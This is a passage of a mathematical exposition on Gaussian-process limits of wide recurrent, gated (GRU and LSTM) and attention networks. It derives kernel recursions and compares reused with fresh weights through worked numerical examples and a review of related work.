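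If φ is controlled, the master theorem applies to this program, so for any finite set of fixed sequences, the outputs after every step converge jointly to a Gaussian vector as n grows. This holds for any σ_w², including values at which the network behaves chaotically. For Lipschitz φ, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) adds an error bound of order 1/√n.

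### The kernel for pairs of steps

Take a second sequence x′₁, …, x′_T′ with states h′_t, and let Σ(s,t) be the limiting covariance between a coordinate of h_s and the same coordinate of h′_t. Choosing the same sequence twice gives the covariances within one sequence. Yang derives the recursion

Σ(s,t) = σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_u²(x_s·x′_t)/m + σ_b²,

where (z,z′) is Gaussian with the variances of h_{s−1} and h′_{t−1} and the covariance Σ(s−1,t−1). If s = 1 or t = 1, the first term is zero, because the network has not yet multiplied anything by W in that sequence. The outputs have the kernel

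K(s,t) = σ_v² E[φ(z)φ(z′)],

where (z,z′) now has the variances of h_s and h′_t and the covariance Σ(s,t).

The three terms of Σ(s,t) come from the three terms of h_t. The first carries over the similarity between the two states one step earlier, the second measures how similar the current inputs are, and the third comes from the shared bias. Since W multiplies both earlier states, the rule for two products with the same matrix applies whether or not s equals t.

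The recursion keeps the lag between the two steps constant. To find the covariance at steps (9,7) one needs the covariance at (8,6), then (7,5), and so on until the shorter sequence reaches its start at (3,1). The only other quantities required are the variances of the individual states. Yang's algorithm handles all pairs together. It applies the expectation to the whole covariance matrix, shifts the result by one step in each sequence, fills the gaps with zeros, and adds the input and bias terms. (The compact formula printed just before the algorithm omits the factor σ_w², but the algorithm itself includes it.)

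### Reused against fresh weights

We can isolate the effect of reusing W by comparing this network with one that draws a new independent matrix W_t at each step t but still shares U, b and v. All sequences use the same W_t at step t. The network with fresh matrices is an ordinary deep network with an extra input at each layer, so the layer-by-layer proof applies to it.

When s = t, both networks obey the same recursion. In each network, the same matrix produces the states of both sequences at step t, and Σ(t,t) depends only on Σ(t−1,t−1) and the variances at step t−1. Since these equations are closed, the two networks have the same variances and the same covariances between two sequences at each step.

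At unequal steps, the fresh network multiplies the hidden states by two different matrices, and the products have zero covariance. The first term of the recursion therefore disappears, leaving Σ(s,t) = σ_u²(x_s·x′_t)/m + σ_b². States at different steps are correlated only through the inputs at those steps and the shared bias.

To illustrate the size of the effect, let φ = erf, σ_w² = σ_u² = σ_v² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, and suppose the input is the same token x three times, scaled so that x·x/m = 1.

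The first preactivation is just Ux, with variance 1. The arcsine formula for erf maps this variance to (2/π) arcsin(1/1.5) ≈ 0.465, so the second preactivation has variance 1.465. Applying the formula again gives 0.536, so the third preactivation has variance 1.536. These variances are the same whether or not the network reuses W.

The covariance between h₁ and h₂ is 1 in both networks, since h₁ contains no product with W. By the arcsine formula, the covariance between φ(h₁) and φ(h₂) is (2/π) arcsin(1/√(1.5 × 1.965)) ≈ 0.396. Reusing W adds this term to the covariance between h₂ and h₃, so Σ(2,3) = 1 + 0.396 = 1.396. With fresh matrices the term is absent, and Σ(2,3) = 1. Applying the formula again gives the covariance between the second and third outputs, which is 0.492 with reused weights and 0.333 with fresh ones.

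| Limiting quantity | Reused W | Fresh W at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Preactivation variance at steps 1, 2, 3 | 1.000, 1.465, 1.536 | 1.000, 1.465, 1.536 |
| Output variance at steps 1, 2, 3 | 0.465, 0.536, 0.544 | 0.465, 0.536, 0.544 |
| Output covariance, steps 1 and 2 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Output covariance, steps 1 and 3 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Output covariance, steps 2 and 3 | 0.492 | 0.333 |
| Variance of the average of the three outputs | 0.455 | 0.420 |

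The difference between reused and fresh weights matters more for prediction than it appears from these numbers. The correlation between the second and third outputs is 0.91 with reused weights and 0.62 with fresh ones. If we observe the second output exactly, the variance of the third falls from 0.544 to 0.092 with reused weights, but only to 0.337 with fresh ones.

### Which outputs reveal the difference

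Many recurrent classifiers use only the output after the last step. If all sequences have the same length, the kernel then needs only covariances at equal steps, so weight reuse makes no difference in the limit. Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, conclude that Bayesian inference with recurrent and deep networks gives identical predictions at infinite width. They derive both kernels with a saddle-point method from statistical physics. The derivation is not rigorous, but its result agrees with Yang's theorem. Their equations for the two architectures differ only in a factor that multiplies the covariance between steps a and b. This factor is 1 for every pair in the recurrent network, but 0 for a ≠ b in the deep one. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026), which treats Bayesian training,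 the same factor is the only structural difference at large width.

Segadlo and colleagues give every sequence the same number of steps, and their conclusion depends on that. If the network reads out only the last step, the kernel between "x x" and "x x x" in the example above is the covariance between steps 2 and 3, which is 0.492 with reused weights and 0.333 with fresh ones. The value for fresh weights also depends on how we number the matrices. If we count them backwards from the last step, both final states use the same last matrix, and the kernel is 0.492, as with reused weights.

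Reuse also matters when the network emits an output after every step or averages its states over time before the readout. The variance of the average includes the covariances between all pairs of steps, which is why it differs between the two networks in the table.

Segadlo and colleagues show that reusing the weights changes nothing if φ is an odd function such as tanh, the input arrives only at the first step and there is no bias, because states at different steps are then uncorrelated. If z and z′ are uncorrelated Gaussians, E[φ(z)φ(z′)] = E[φ(z)]E[φ(z′)], and both factors are zero for an odd function. The covariance between the first state and any later state is zero because U is independent of W, and the recursion then keeps every other covariance between different steps at zero.

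For ReLU, the covariances between steps do not vanish. Segadlo and colleagues simulated 100 networks of width 2,000 over 30 steps, and the average covariances matched the theory. They also found that recurrent networks usually approach their limit more slowly than deep ones.

### Yang's simulation with two sentences

Yang tested the recurrent limit on the two example sentences, the nine-word one about the fox and the dog and the seven-word version without "quick" and "lazy". Each word was represented by a 100-dimensional GloVe embedding, a standard type of word vector. The networks had 1,000 neurons and used φ = erf instead of tanh because of the closed formula.

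Yang sampled 100,000 random networks and plotted their pairs of outputs after the last word of each sentence as a two-dimensional histogram. The level curves of the predicted Gaussian fit it closely. These outputs come after steps 7 and 9, so the plot tests a covariance at unequal steps, where the prediction depends on the reuse of W. The histogram shows only two of the 16 outputs, but Yang also estimated the full 16 × 16 covariance matrix with 100 networks and found that its entries typically fluctuated around their limits by at most a tenth of their size.

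Yang notes that the output after "lazy" in the longer sentence correlates strongly with the output after "dog" in the shorter one, even though the embeddings of the two words are not similar. The correlation arises because the two words are at steps 8 and 7, a lag of one, and going back from there the recursion pairs "the", "over", "jumps", "fox" and "brown" with the same words in the shorter sentence. These five identical pairs build up the covariance that W passes on. If each step used a fresh matrix, the covariance between the two preactivations would contain only the similarity of "lazy" and "dog" and the bias variance.

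### Earlier theory of random recurrent networks

Physicists and mathematicians had studied random recurrent networks for decades before Yang's theorem, mostly as models of the brain. They usually worked in continuous time, where each neuron relaxes towards rest while receiving a weighted sum of the others' activity. *Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (Touboul, 2026) reviews this work. In the early 1980s Stuart Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang proved that in linear networks, where a neuron's activity is proportional to its state, the neurons converge to independent copies of one Gaussian process. They conjectured a similar limit for nonlinear networks. In that limit, a neuron's input from the others is a Gaussian process whose covariance between times s and t is σ²E[S(x_s)S(x_t)], where S is the nonlinearity and σ² the scaled weight variance. This corresponds to the first term in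 Yang's recursion. In discrete time one can compute the covariance step by step, but in continuous time the formula gives an implicit equation, since the law of x appears on both sides.

In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers used such an equation to show that all neurons settle to rest when the random connections between them are weak, but the activity becomes chaotic once the connections are strong enough.

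A rigorous theorem for nonlinear networks in discrete time came from Olivier Moynot and Manuel Samuelides in 2002, and Samuelides and Cessac, in *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics*, give an account of it. The model is

u_i(t+1) = Σ_j J_ij f(u_j(t)) + w_i(t+1) − θ,

where u_i is the potential of neuron i, f is a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1, θ is a threshold, and the weights J_ij are independent with mean J̄/n and variance J²/n. The model differs from a modern recurrent network in the noise w_i(t+1), an independent Gaussian for every neuron and every step. The neurons start from independent random potentials, and the number of steps is fixed.

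By the theorem, the empirical distribution of the n trajectories (u_i(0), …, u_i(T)) converges to a fixed law, and the probability of a given deviation from that law decays exponentially in n. This is called a large-deviation principle. Any fixed number of neurons therefore become independent in the limit. The random input to a neuron has covariance J²E[f(u(s))f(u(t))] between steps s+1 and t+1, so this theory already included the covariances across time that distinguish reused weights.

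The result comes close to a Gaussian process limit. Since f is continuous and bounded, the average of f(u_i(s))f(u_i(t)) over neurons converges to a constant. By the test from the fully connected case, an independent readout would then give jointly Gaussian outputs over all the steps of one run. However, the theorem does not cover several input sequences passing through the same weights, so it does not give a kernel on sequences. It also requires the noise, whose variance can be arbitrarily small but not zero, because the proof compares the coupled network with one whose neurons do not interact, and the noise has to give their trajectories a density. Yang's theorem requires no noise, because Gaussian conditioning handles the dependence on W directly.

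In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018) set out to predict how long a random recurrent network retains information about its input. They noted that the central limit theorem fails because the state h_{t−1} depends on W, so they did the calculation as if each step had its own independent matrix. They compared the results with simulations of networks with and without reused matrices, and found that ignoring the reuse caused quantitative errors but did not change the qualitative results.

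Their calculation follows two sequences whose inputs have the same cosine similarity at every step. The similarity between the two preactivation vectors approaches a fixed value c*, and near this value the distance shrinks by a factor

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)φ′(z′)]

per step, where (z,z′) has the limiting covariance. When χ < 1, the network forgets earlier differences on a timescale of −1/log χ steps. In deep networks with an input only at the first layer, suitable weight variances make this timescale infinite. Chen and colleagues find that in recurrent networks the differences between the inputs at each step keep c* below 1 and so limit the memory.

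All the covariances in this calculation are between the two sequences at the same step. The fresh-weight recursion gives the correct infinite-width limit of these covariances for the reused-weight network at any fixed step, as Yang's theorem later confirmed. Any discrepancies in them can therefore come only from finite width.

### Reservoir computing

The recurrent kernel has a direct application in reservoir computing, a method that keeps a recurrent network's random weights fixed and trains only the linear readout. Suppose that we fit the readout to k training states by ridge regression, minimising the squared error plus λ|v|². Linear algebra gives the prediction for a new state as

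qᵀ(Q + λI)⁻¹y,

where y contains the k training targets, Q is the k × k matrix of empirical kernels between training states, and q contains the empirical kernels between the new state and the training states. This formula is exact at any width. If k stays fixed while n grows, Q and q converge to K/σ_v², and the prediction converges to the posterior mean of the Gaussian process with kernel K and noise variance λσ_v². In the limit, then, training the readout is the same as regression with the recurrent kernel, as Yang remarks.

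Michiel Hermans and Benjamin Schrauwen derived the formula for this kernel in 2012, without a proof of convergence. Dong, Ohana and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Computing meets Recurrent Kernels and Structured Transforms*, proved convergence at a rate of 1/√n, but only for bounded φ and for weights redrawn at every step. Although their simulations used fixed weights, the squared error still fell like 1/n for erf and Fourier features at every weight variance they tried. ReLU networks also converged when σ_w² was 0.25 or 1, but at σ_w² = 4 the error grew with the number of steps. The kernel itself grows in that case, because ReLU halves the second moment and a weight variance of 4 therefore at least doubles the preactivation variance at each step.

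Dong and colleagues then predicted a chaotic system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, discretised to 100 dimensions. The training states came from different steps of one long run, so the kernel matrix consisted mostly of covariances across time. To compute the covariance between two steps, they assumed that the reservoir forgets its distant past and applied the recursion for reused weights to two input windows of the same fixed length, one ending at each step. The recursion started from zero and paired the windows' inputs in order.

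The reservoirs were trained on 70,000 points and the kernel method on 7,000 of these, because the full kernel matrix did not fit in memory. Both predicted the system for a few characteristic times, each being the time in which small errors grow by a factor of e. As the reservoirs grew, their error approached that of the kernel method. The limit argument above does not guarantee this agreement, because it keeps the number of training points fixed while the width grows, and here the points far outnumbered the 3,996 neurons of the reservoirs whose forecasts are plotted.

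The kernel is also faster at some stages and slower at others. Dong and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics processor with 10,000 training points and 2,000 test points. They included a structured reservoir, which replaces the random weight matrix with a product of fast Hadamard transforms and random sign changes.

| Method | Neurons | Recurrent pass | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
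| Dense random weights | 8,092 | 10.4 s | 0.16 s | 15.4 s |
| Structured weights | 32,668 | 3.6 s | 2.57 s | 13.0 s |
| Recurrent kernel | infinite | 0.7 s | 0.09 s | 23.0 s |

The dense matrix no longer fitted in memory at 16,284 neurons. The kernel method is slow at prediction because it must compare each new state with every training point, and these comparisons cannot run in one batch because each forecast in this task becomes the next input. *Comparison of Reservoir Computing topologies using the Recurrent Kernel approach* (2024) extends the method to reservoirs with sparse weights, several layers, or leaky neurons, which keep part of their previous state at each step.

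## Gated recurrent units: GRU and LSTM

A simple recurrent network replaces its whole state at every step. Gated networks control how much of the old state they keep by using gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors coordinate by coordinate. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997, and Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 2014.

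At each step, a GRU computes three preactivations from the previous state h_{t−1} and the input x_t:

z_t = W_z h_{t−1} + U_z x_t + b_z

r_t = W_r h_{t−1} + U_r x_t + b_r

g_t = W_g(γ(r_t) ⊙ h_{t−1}) + U_g x_t + b_g

It then updates the state:

h_t = (1 − γ(z_t)) ⊙ h_{t−1} + γ(z_t) ⊙ φ(g_t).

Here ⊙ is the coordinatewise product, γ is usually the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and φ is usually tanh. The vector h_t is now the state, whereas in the simple recurrent network above it was a preactivation. The vector φ(g_t) is the candidate for the new state. In coordinates where the update gate γ(z_t) is near 0, the old state stays almost unchanged, and where it is near 1, the candidate replaces the old state. The reset gate γ(r_t) controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

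The output after step t is v·h_t/√n. All matrices, biases and the readout are independent Gaussians, scaled as in the simple recurrent network. The initial state h₀ is zero unless stated otherwise.

### Unrolling the state

In the simple recurrent network, each hidden vector is a fixed function of one Gaussian preactivation. This is not true of the GRU, because h_t contains the product of γ(z_t) and the previous state, and the previous state is not Gaussian. NETSOR's Nonlin rule applies only to G-vars, so the update equation is not a valid line of a NETSOR program.

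Yang gets round this by substituting the equation into itself until only preactivations remain. With h₀ = 0,

h_t = Σ_{i=1}^{t} a_{i,t} ⊙ φ(g_i), where a_{i,t} = γ(z_i) ⊙ (1 − γ(z_{i+1})) ⊙ … ⊙ (1 − γ(z_t)).

The factor a_{i,t} is the share of candidate i that remains in the state at step t. Each coordinate of h_t is one fixed function of the same coordinate of z₁, …, z_t and g₁, …, g_t, so a single Nonlin line with 2t arguments computes h_t. The vector γ(r_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} can be unrolled in the same way. The published program has r₁ instead of r₂ in step 2, but the kernel formulas use the right index. Yang also describes an equivalent version of the language that composes the functions automatically, which keeps the program short.

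The functions here are also controlled, as the master theorem requires. The shares a_{1,t}, …, a_{t,t} and the leftover share of h₀ are non-negative and add up to 1, so every coordinate of the state is a weighted average of h₀ and the candidates. With φ = tanh and h₀ = 0, each coordinate stays between −1 and 1.

By the theorem, the empirical kernel h_s·h_t/n therefore converges to a fixed number for every pair of steps, whether the steps come from the same sequence or from two different ones. This convergence is sufficient for Gaussian outputs, so the outputs of a GRU over any finite set of sequences converge jointly to a Gaussian vector, although the state is far from Gaussian.

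### Which preactivations become independent

In the limiting covariance, two products are correlated only if they use the same matrix. The preactivations at one coordinate therefore split into three groups, (z₁, …, z_T), (r₁, …, r_T) and (g₁, …, g_T), which are independent of each other in the limit. Within a group, the preactivations at different steps are correlated through the reused W, the shared bias and any similarity between inputs.

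At finite width the groups depend on each other, because all three matrices multiply the same past states and r_t enters the formula for g_t. But W_g mixes all n coordinates, so each coordinate of g_t depends on r_t only through averages over the whole vector, and these averages become constant as n grows.

The reset gate at step t is independent of the state it multiplies, h_{t−1}, because h_{t−1} depends only on the z and g groups. The update gate is not independent of h_{t−1}, because h_{t−1} contains γ(z₁), …, γ(z_{t−1}), and z_t is correlated with all of them.

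Some software applies the reset gate after multiplying by W_g, as γ(r_t) ⊙ (W_g h_{t−1}). The argument of φ is then no longer Gaussian, since it contains a product of a gate and a Gaussian. A NETSOR program can still express this network by moving the product inside the Nonlin line, so the outputs still have a Gaussian process limit, but with a different kernel.

### The kernel for one sequence

Let Q(s,t) be the limit of h_s·h_t/n, with Q(s,t) = 0 if s or t is 0. Write A(s,t) for the limiting covariance of z_s and z_t, which is also that of r_s and r_t, and B(s,t) for that of g_s and g_t. The rule for two products with the same matrix gives

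A(s,t) = σ_w² Q(s−1,t−1) + σ_u²(x_s·x_t)/m + σ_b²

B(s,t) = σ_w² E[γ(r_s)γ(r_t)] Q(s−1,t−1) + σ_u²(x_s·x_t)/m + σ_b².

The second line contains a product of two expectations because the r group is independent of the states. Multiplying the unrolled forms of h_s and h_t and using the independence of the z and g groups gives

Q(s,t) = Σ_{i=1}^{s} Σ_{j=1}^{t} E[φ(g_i)φ(g_j)] · E[a_{i,s} a_{j,t}],

and the outputs have the kernel K(s,t) = σ_v² Q(s,t). The covariances at steps s and t need Q only at earlier steps, so one can compute everything in order. For two sequences the formulas are the same, with s counting steps in one and t in the other.

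These equations differ from the printed ones in three places. Yang's formula for the covariance of W_z h_{s−1} and W_z h_{t−1} sums up to s and t instead of s−1 and t−1, which would make the recursion circular. The formula for the candidate multiplies by σ_w² a second time, which is correct only when σ_w² = 1. The summary sets the covariances of the full preactivations to zero at the first step, but only the products with W are zero there. Yang's formula for the output kernel is correct.

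Reusing the weights across time steps affects the variance of a GRU's output at a single step, which it did not do in the simple recurrent network. This is because Q(t,t) contains expectations of gates at several different steps, so it depends on the covariances across time.

### From gates to orthant probabilities

For general γ, the expectation E[a_{i,s} a_{j,t}] is an integral over as many Gaussian variables as there are steps, and Yang calls the general case hopeless. It becomes tractable for φ = erf and γ = (1 + erf)/2, which resemble tanh and the sigmoid. If ε is a Gaussian with variance ½, then γ(u) is exactly the probability that u + ε ≥ 0. A product of gates is therefore the probability that several Gaussians are all non-negative, each with its own independent ε. Since 1 − γ(u) = γ(−u), the factors 1 − γ only flip signs. Such a probability is called a Gaussian orthant probability,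 and statisticians have good numerical routines for it. (Yang proves the identity with Fourier transforms.)

In two dimensions, the orthant probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation after adding the noise. In three dimensions, it is 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of the three pairwise correlations divided by 4π. In four or more dimensions, there is no elementary formula in general.

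Take σ_w² = σ_u² = σ_v² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, and feed the network the same token twice, with x·x/m = 1.

At step 1, all three preactivations have variance 1. The state is γ(z₁)φ(g₁), so its second moment is E[γ(z₁)²] E[φ(g₁)²] = 0.366 × 0.465 = 0.170.

At step 2, the gate preactivations have variance 1 + 0.170 = 1.170. The mean square of the reset gate is 0.374, so the candidate preactivation has variance 1 + 0.374 × 0.170 = 1.064. All covariances between steps 1 and 2 equal 1, because W multiplies the zero vector at step 1.

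The covariance of the two states has one term for each surviving candidate:

Q(1,2) = E[φ(g₁)²] E[γ(z₁)²(1 − γ(z₂))] + E[φ(g₁)φ(g₂)] E[γ(z₁)γ(z₂)]

= 0.465 × 0.0742 + 0.453 × 0.359 = 0.197.

The variance at step 2 has three terms. The first candidate contributes 0.465 × 0.0338, where the second factor is a four-dimensional orthant probability that needs numerical integration. The cross term is 2 × 0.453 × 0.0632, and the second candidate contributes 0.476 × 0.374. Their sum is Q(2,2) = 0.251.

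| Limiting quantity | Variance, step 1 | Variance, step 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update and reset preactivations | 1.000 | 1.170 | 1.000 |
| Candidate preactivation | 1.000 | 1.064 | 1.000 |
| Output | 0.170 | 0.251 | 0.197 |

The two outputs have correlation 0.95. For the simple recurrent network with the same variances and the same input, it was 0.79.

The amount of computation grows quickly with sequence length. Each entry of the kernel is a double sum, and the term for i and j requires an orthant probability in (s − i + 1) + (t − j + 1) dimensions. For Yang's two example sentences, of seven and nine words, there are 28 + 45 = 73 shares a_{i,t}, so the full 16 × 16 kernel requires up to 2,701 different orthant probabilities, the largest in 18 dimensions. For the same sentences, the simple recurrent network needs 136 expectations over two variables.

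### The LSTM as a program

The LSTM has two vectors that it carries forward, a cell state c_t and a hidden state h_t. Yang omits its program as similar to the GRU's, but the differences matter for the kernel. Each step has four preactivations, for the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t, the output gate o_t and the candidate d_t:

k_t = W_k h_{t−1} + U_k x_t + b_k, for k = f, i, o, d.

The two states follow from them:

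c_t = γ(f_t) ⊙ c_{t−1} + γ(i_t) ⊙ φ(d_t)

h_t = γ(o_t) ⊙ φ(c_t).

The forget gate scales down the old cell state, the input gate scales the candidate that the network adds to it, and the output gate controls which coordinates of the cell are visible to the next step and to the readout. Unrolling gives

c_t = c₀ ⊙ γ(f₁) ⊙ … ⊙ γ(f_t) + Σ_{j=1}^{t} φ(d_j) ⊙ γ(i_j) ⊙ γ(f_{j+1}) ⊙ … ⊙ γ(f_t).

The program's inputs are the matrices W_f, W_i, W_o and W_d, the Gaussian vectors U_k x_t and b_k, the readout v and any nonzero initial states. Each step adds four MatMul lines, four LinComb lines and one Nonlin line. The Nonlin line computes h_t from o_t and all the f, i and d vectors so far, which makes 3t + 1 arguments. The cell state needs no line of its own because no matrix multiplies it.

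The conditions of the master theorem hold one by one:

- The program is a finite list without loops, provided the number of steps is fixed as n grows.
- It multiplies by Gaussian matrices with entry variance proportional to 1/n, and never by a transpose.
- The input vectors have independent and identically distributed Gaussian coordinates. Their means may be nonzero, so the common practice of starting the forget bias at a positive constant is allowed.
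- All vectors share the width n, as they must, since the gates multiply them coordinate by coordinate.
- The Nonlin functions are controlled. With sigmoid gates and φ = tanh, |h_t| < 1 whatever the initial cell state is.
- The readout is independent of everything else and appears only at the end.

So the LSTM outputs also converge to a Gaussian process. The four groups of preactivations are independent in the limit, and the output gate separates from the cell:

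K(s,t) = σ_v² E[γ(o_s)γ(o_t)] · E[φ(c_s)φ(c_t)].

The second factor is harder to compute than anything in the GRU kernel. A GRU state is a sum of products of functions of Gaussians, so its second moments split into separate expectations. In the LSTM, φ acts on the whole sum, so no such split exists. The orthant trick fails for the same reason. One can instead estimate the factor by drawing many independent copies of the limiting preactivations at one coordinate, with the right covariance across steps, running the cell equation on each copy, and averaging φ(c_s)φ(c_t).

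In the peephole LSTM variant, the matrices multiply c_{t−1} instead of h_{t−1}. The recursion then needs only second moments of the cell state, which expand into products, and erf-type gates again lead to orthant probabilities.

### The Lipschitz condition and the initial state

In 2026, Agazzi and colleagues proved an error bound of order 1/√n. The bound requires every Nonlin function to be Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded everywhere, which is a stricter condition than the master theorem's. Their examples and experiments include a simple recurrent network but no gated one, so one has to check by hand whether the gates meet this condition.

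The function γ(r)h is not Lipschitz in (r, h), because its slope in r, γ′(r)h, is unbounded if h can be any real number. In a GRU with φ = tanh, however, the state is a weighted average of h₀ and the candidates. If the coordinates of h₀ lie between −M and M for some M ≥ 1, those of all later states do too, and changing the functions outside that range does not affect the computation. Inside it, the slope of the update in z_t is at most (1 + M)/4 for a sigmoid gate. The bound therefore applies to GRUs that start from zero or any bounded state.

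If h₀ is a Gaussian vector, the error bound does not apply, because the unrolled state contains the term h₀(1 − γ(z₁))…(1 − γ(z_t)), whose slope in z₁ is unbounded. The bound also fails at the first step for a GRU with ReLU candidates, for the same reason. The Gaussian process limit still holds in both cases, since the functions remain controlled. Agazzi and colleagues also prove an extended theorem under a weaker condition, but it allows products of a vector with scalars, such as attention weights, and not coordinatewise products of two vectors.

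The LSTM needs weaker assumptions because of its outer tanh. Let P be the product of c₀ with all the forget gates, and R the rest of the cell state, which satisfies |R| ≤ t. A sigmoid obeys γ′ = γ(1 − γ), so the part of the slope of h_t in f₁ that involves c₀ is at most |P| φ′(P + R). This is bounded because φ′ decays exponentially for tanh. The bound therefore covers LSTMs with sigmoid gates and tanh even when c₀ is Gaussian. The argument fails for the erf-type gate because γ′/γ is unbounded as f₁ → −∞, so c₀ must again be bounded.

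### Mean-field calculations before the theorem

Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019) had already computed variances and correlations for wide gated networks in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, to choose good initial weights. They followed two input sequences through the same network and tracked the mean, second moment and correlation of the two states at each step.

Like Chen and colleagues before them, they treated each W as independent of the state it multiplies, which they called the untied weights assumption. They expected reused weights to make the states more correlated across time, but thought that similarity between the input tokens might matter more. Under this assumption, the update gate in their GRU recursion is independent of the old state.

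The later theorem justifies part of this. Even with reused weights, the preactivations at any fixed step become Gaussian, and different gates become independent of each other. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's output gate are independent of the states they multiply, but the update and forget gates are not. In the repeated-token example, treating z₂ and g₂ as independent of h₁ gives a variance of 0.241 at step 2 instead of 0.251. This error comes from the shared input matrix, because W has multiplied only one nonzero state by then.

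Using three mutually orthogonal tokens with the same variances isolates the effect of W. The first difference then appears at step 3, where the output variance is 0.2705 with reused matrices and 0.2719 with fresh ones. The covariance between the outputs at steps 2 and 3 is 0.1206 and 0.1207, respectively. In the simple recurrent network, this covariance would be zero for such inputs with or without reuse, because erf is odd. In the GRU, most of it comes from the part of the state that passes directly to the next step, whichever matrices the GRU uses. The untied recursion can therefore be a good approximation even though it is not the exact limit.

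For the LSTM, Gilboa and colleagues noted that the cell state depends on more and more Gaussian variables as t grows. The unrolled formula in their table of architectures has one forget gate too many in each term, but the update equation they use is correct. Under the untied assumption, the long-run distribution of a cell coordinate X satisfies X = XY + Z in distribution, where Y is a forget gate, Z is a gated candidate, and X is independent of both. Probabilists call such a variable a perpetuity. Gilboa and colleagues sampled it by iterating the cell equation and found that about 100 samples and 100 iterations gave reasonably accurate values.

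This perpetuity does not have the heavy tails that, they also remark, perpetuities are known for. Power-law tails require either a heavy-tailed Z or a multiplier Y that sometimes exceeds 1, but here |Z| < 1 and a sigmoid gate is always below 1, so every moment of the cell state is finite. With reused weights, successive forget gates are correlated, so the perpetuity equation no longer holds exactly, and Yang's theorem, which covers a fixed number of steps, does not give a replacement.

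Gilboa and colleagues used their recursion to derive a forgetting timescale for gated networks, ξ = −1/log χ, analogous to the one for simple recurrent networks. They tested it by training networks to classify a handwritten digit that arrived at the first step and was followed by noise. With untied weights, the sequence length at which training began to fail followed multiples of ξ for the GRU and both kinds of LSTM, though they saw some deviations when weights were reused.

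The initialisation they recommend makes ξ large by taking the variances of the recurrent matrices towards zero and the mean of the forget bias towards infinity. On CIFAR-10 images fed in as sequences of pixels, an LSTM initialised this way reached 61.8% test accuracy, compared with 58.8% for a standard LSTM. The covariance formulas above help to explain why a calculation that assumes untied weights could guide this choice. Reusing W affects the formulas only through the term σ_w² Q(s−1,t−1), which vanishes as σ_w² goes to zero, so tied and untied networks then have nearly the same kernel.

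## Attention with scores divided by the width

The gates of a GRU or an LSTM act on each coordinate separately, whereas attention combines the tokens of a sequence using a few weights that are computed from whole vectors and shared by every coordinate. If those weights stay random as the width grows, the empirical kernel also stays random, and the outputs are not Gaussian in the limit. Whether the weights stay random depends on how the attention scores are scaled.

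### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer receives s token vectors x₁, …, x_s of dimension n. Random matrices turn each token into a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The score measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j:

p_ij = q_i·k_j/n.

The softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

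a_ij = exp(p_ij) / Σ_l exp(p_il), y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

A layer with several heads runs this computation once per head, in parallel, with separate matrices. It multiplies each head's output by one more random matrix and adds the results. In practice the queries and keys of a head are shorter than the token vectors (GPT-3 has 96 heads of dimension 128), and the divisor depends on this head dimension. Here the queries and keys have dimension n unless stated otherwise.

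### Why the divisor matters

Given the tokens, the n products q_iα k_jα in a score are independent and identically distributed. Dividing their sum by n gives an average, which converges to the mean of one product. Agazzi and colleagues call this the law-of-large-numbers scaling.

The original transformer divides the score by √n. If the products summed in the score have mean zero, the score converges to a Gaussian variable by the central limit theorem, so it stays random at any width. Otherwise, the score grows like √n. Yang describes both cases in a closing remark on attention.

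For example, suppose W_Q = W_K with entries of variance 1/n, and take two tokens with x_i·x_i/n = 1 and correlation 0.5. If we divide by n, the first token's scores converge to 1 for itself and 0.5 for the other token, so its attention weights converge to e/(e + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62 and 0.38. If we divide by √n instead, the two scores differ by about 0.5√n. At n = 64 this difference is about 4, which gives the token a weight of about 0.98 on itself, and this weight tends to 1 as n grows.

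### From fixed scores to a Gaussian process

Yang proves that networks with attention converge to Gaussian processes in finite-dimensional distribution when the attention scores are divided by the width n. The proof treats the attention weights as scalar parameters of a NETSOR+ program, so the theorem assumes parameter control and rank stability.

For one layer, the argument has three steps. First, each score converges to a constant. Then each weight converges too, because the softmax is continuous. Write a°_ij for the limits. Finally, replace a_ij by a°_ij in the output. At coordinate α this changes y_i by at most

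max_j |a_ij − a°_ij| · Σ_j |v_jα|.

The first factor tends to zero and the second has a finite average over α, so the replacement does not affect the limit. This inequality is exactly what parameter control requires. The layer now behaves like a fixed linear combination of the values, and the empirical kernel of two outputs converges:

y_i·y_j/n → Σ_l Σ_m a°_il a°_jm V(l,m),

where V(l,m) is the limit of v_l·v_m/n. By the test from the fully connected case, an independent readout gives Gaussian outputs.

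This argument does not need Gaussian conditioning, because a standard transformer has new matrices in every layer, and within a layer each matrix multiplies only vectors that do not depend on it. The tokens correspond to the several inputs in the fully connected proof. Conditioning is needed when a transformer applies the same block repeatedly, as a recurrent network does.

### Masks and layer normalisation

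In a transformer that generates text, tokens must not attend to later tokens. Masked attention therefore sets the scores of later tokens to −∞ before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. The infinite-width argument still holds because the mask is the same at every width.

For layer normalisation, let Ω be the limiting matrix of inner products of some vectors, each divided by n, and ν_i the limiting mean of the coordinates of vector i. After normalisation, the entries become

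(Ω_ij − ν_iν_j) / √((Ω_ii − ν_i²)(Ω_jj − ν_j²)).

Normalisation thus replaces covariances by correlations, provided that the limiting variances are positive.

### The transformer kernel

Yang works out the kernel for a simplified transformer with one head and no positional embeddings. One vector k_i = U x_i serves as query, key and value. Each layer computes

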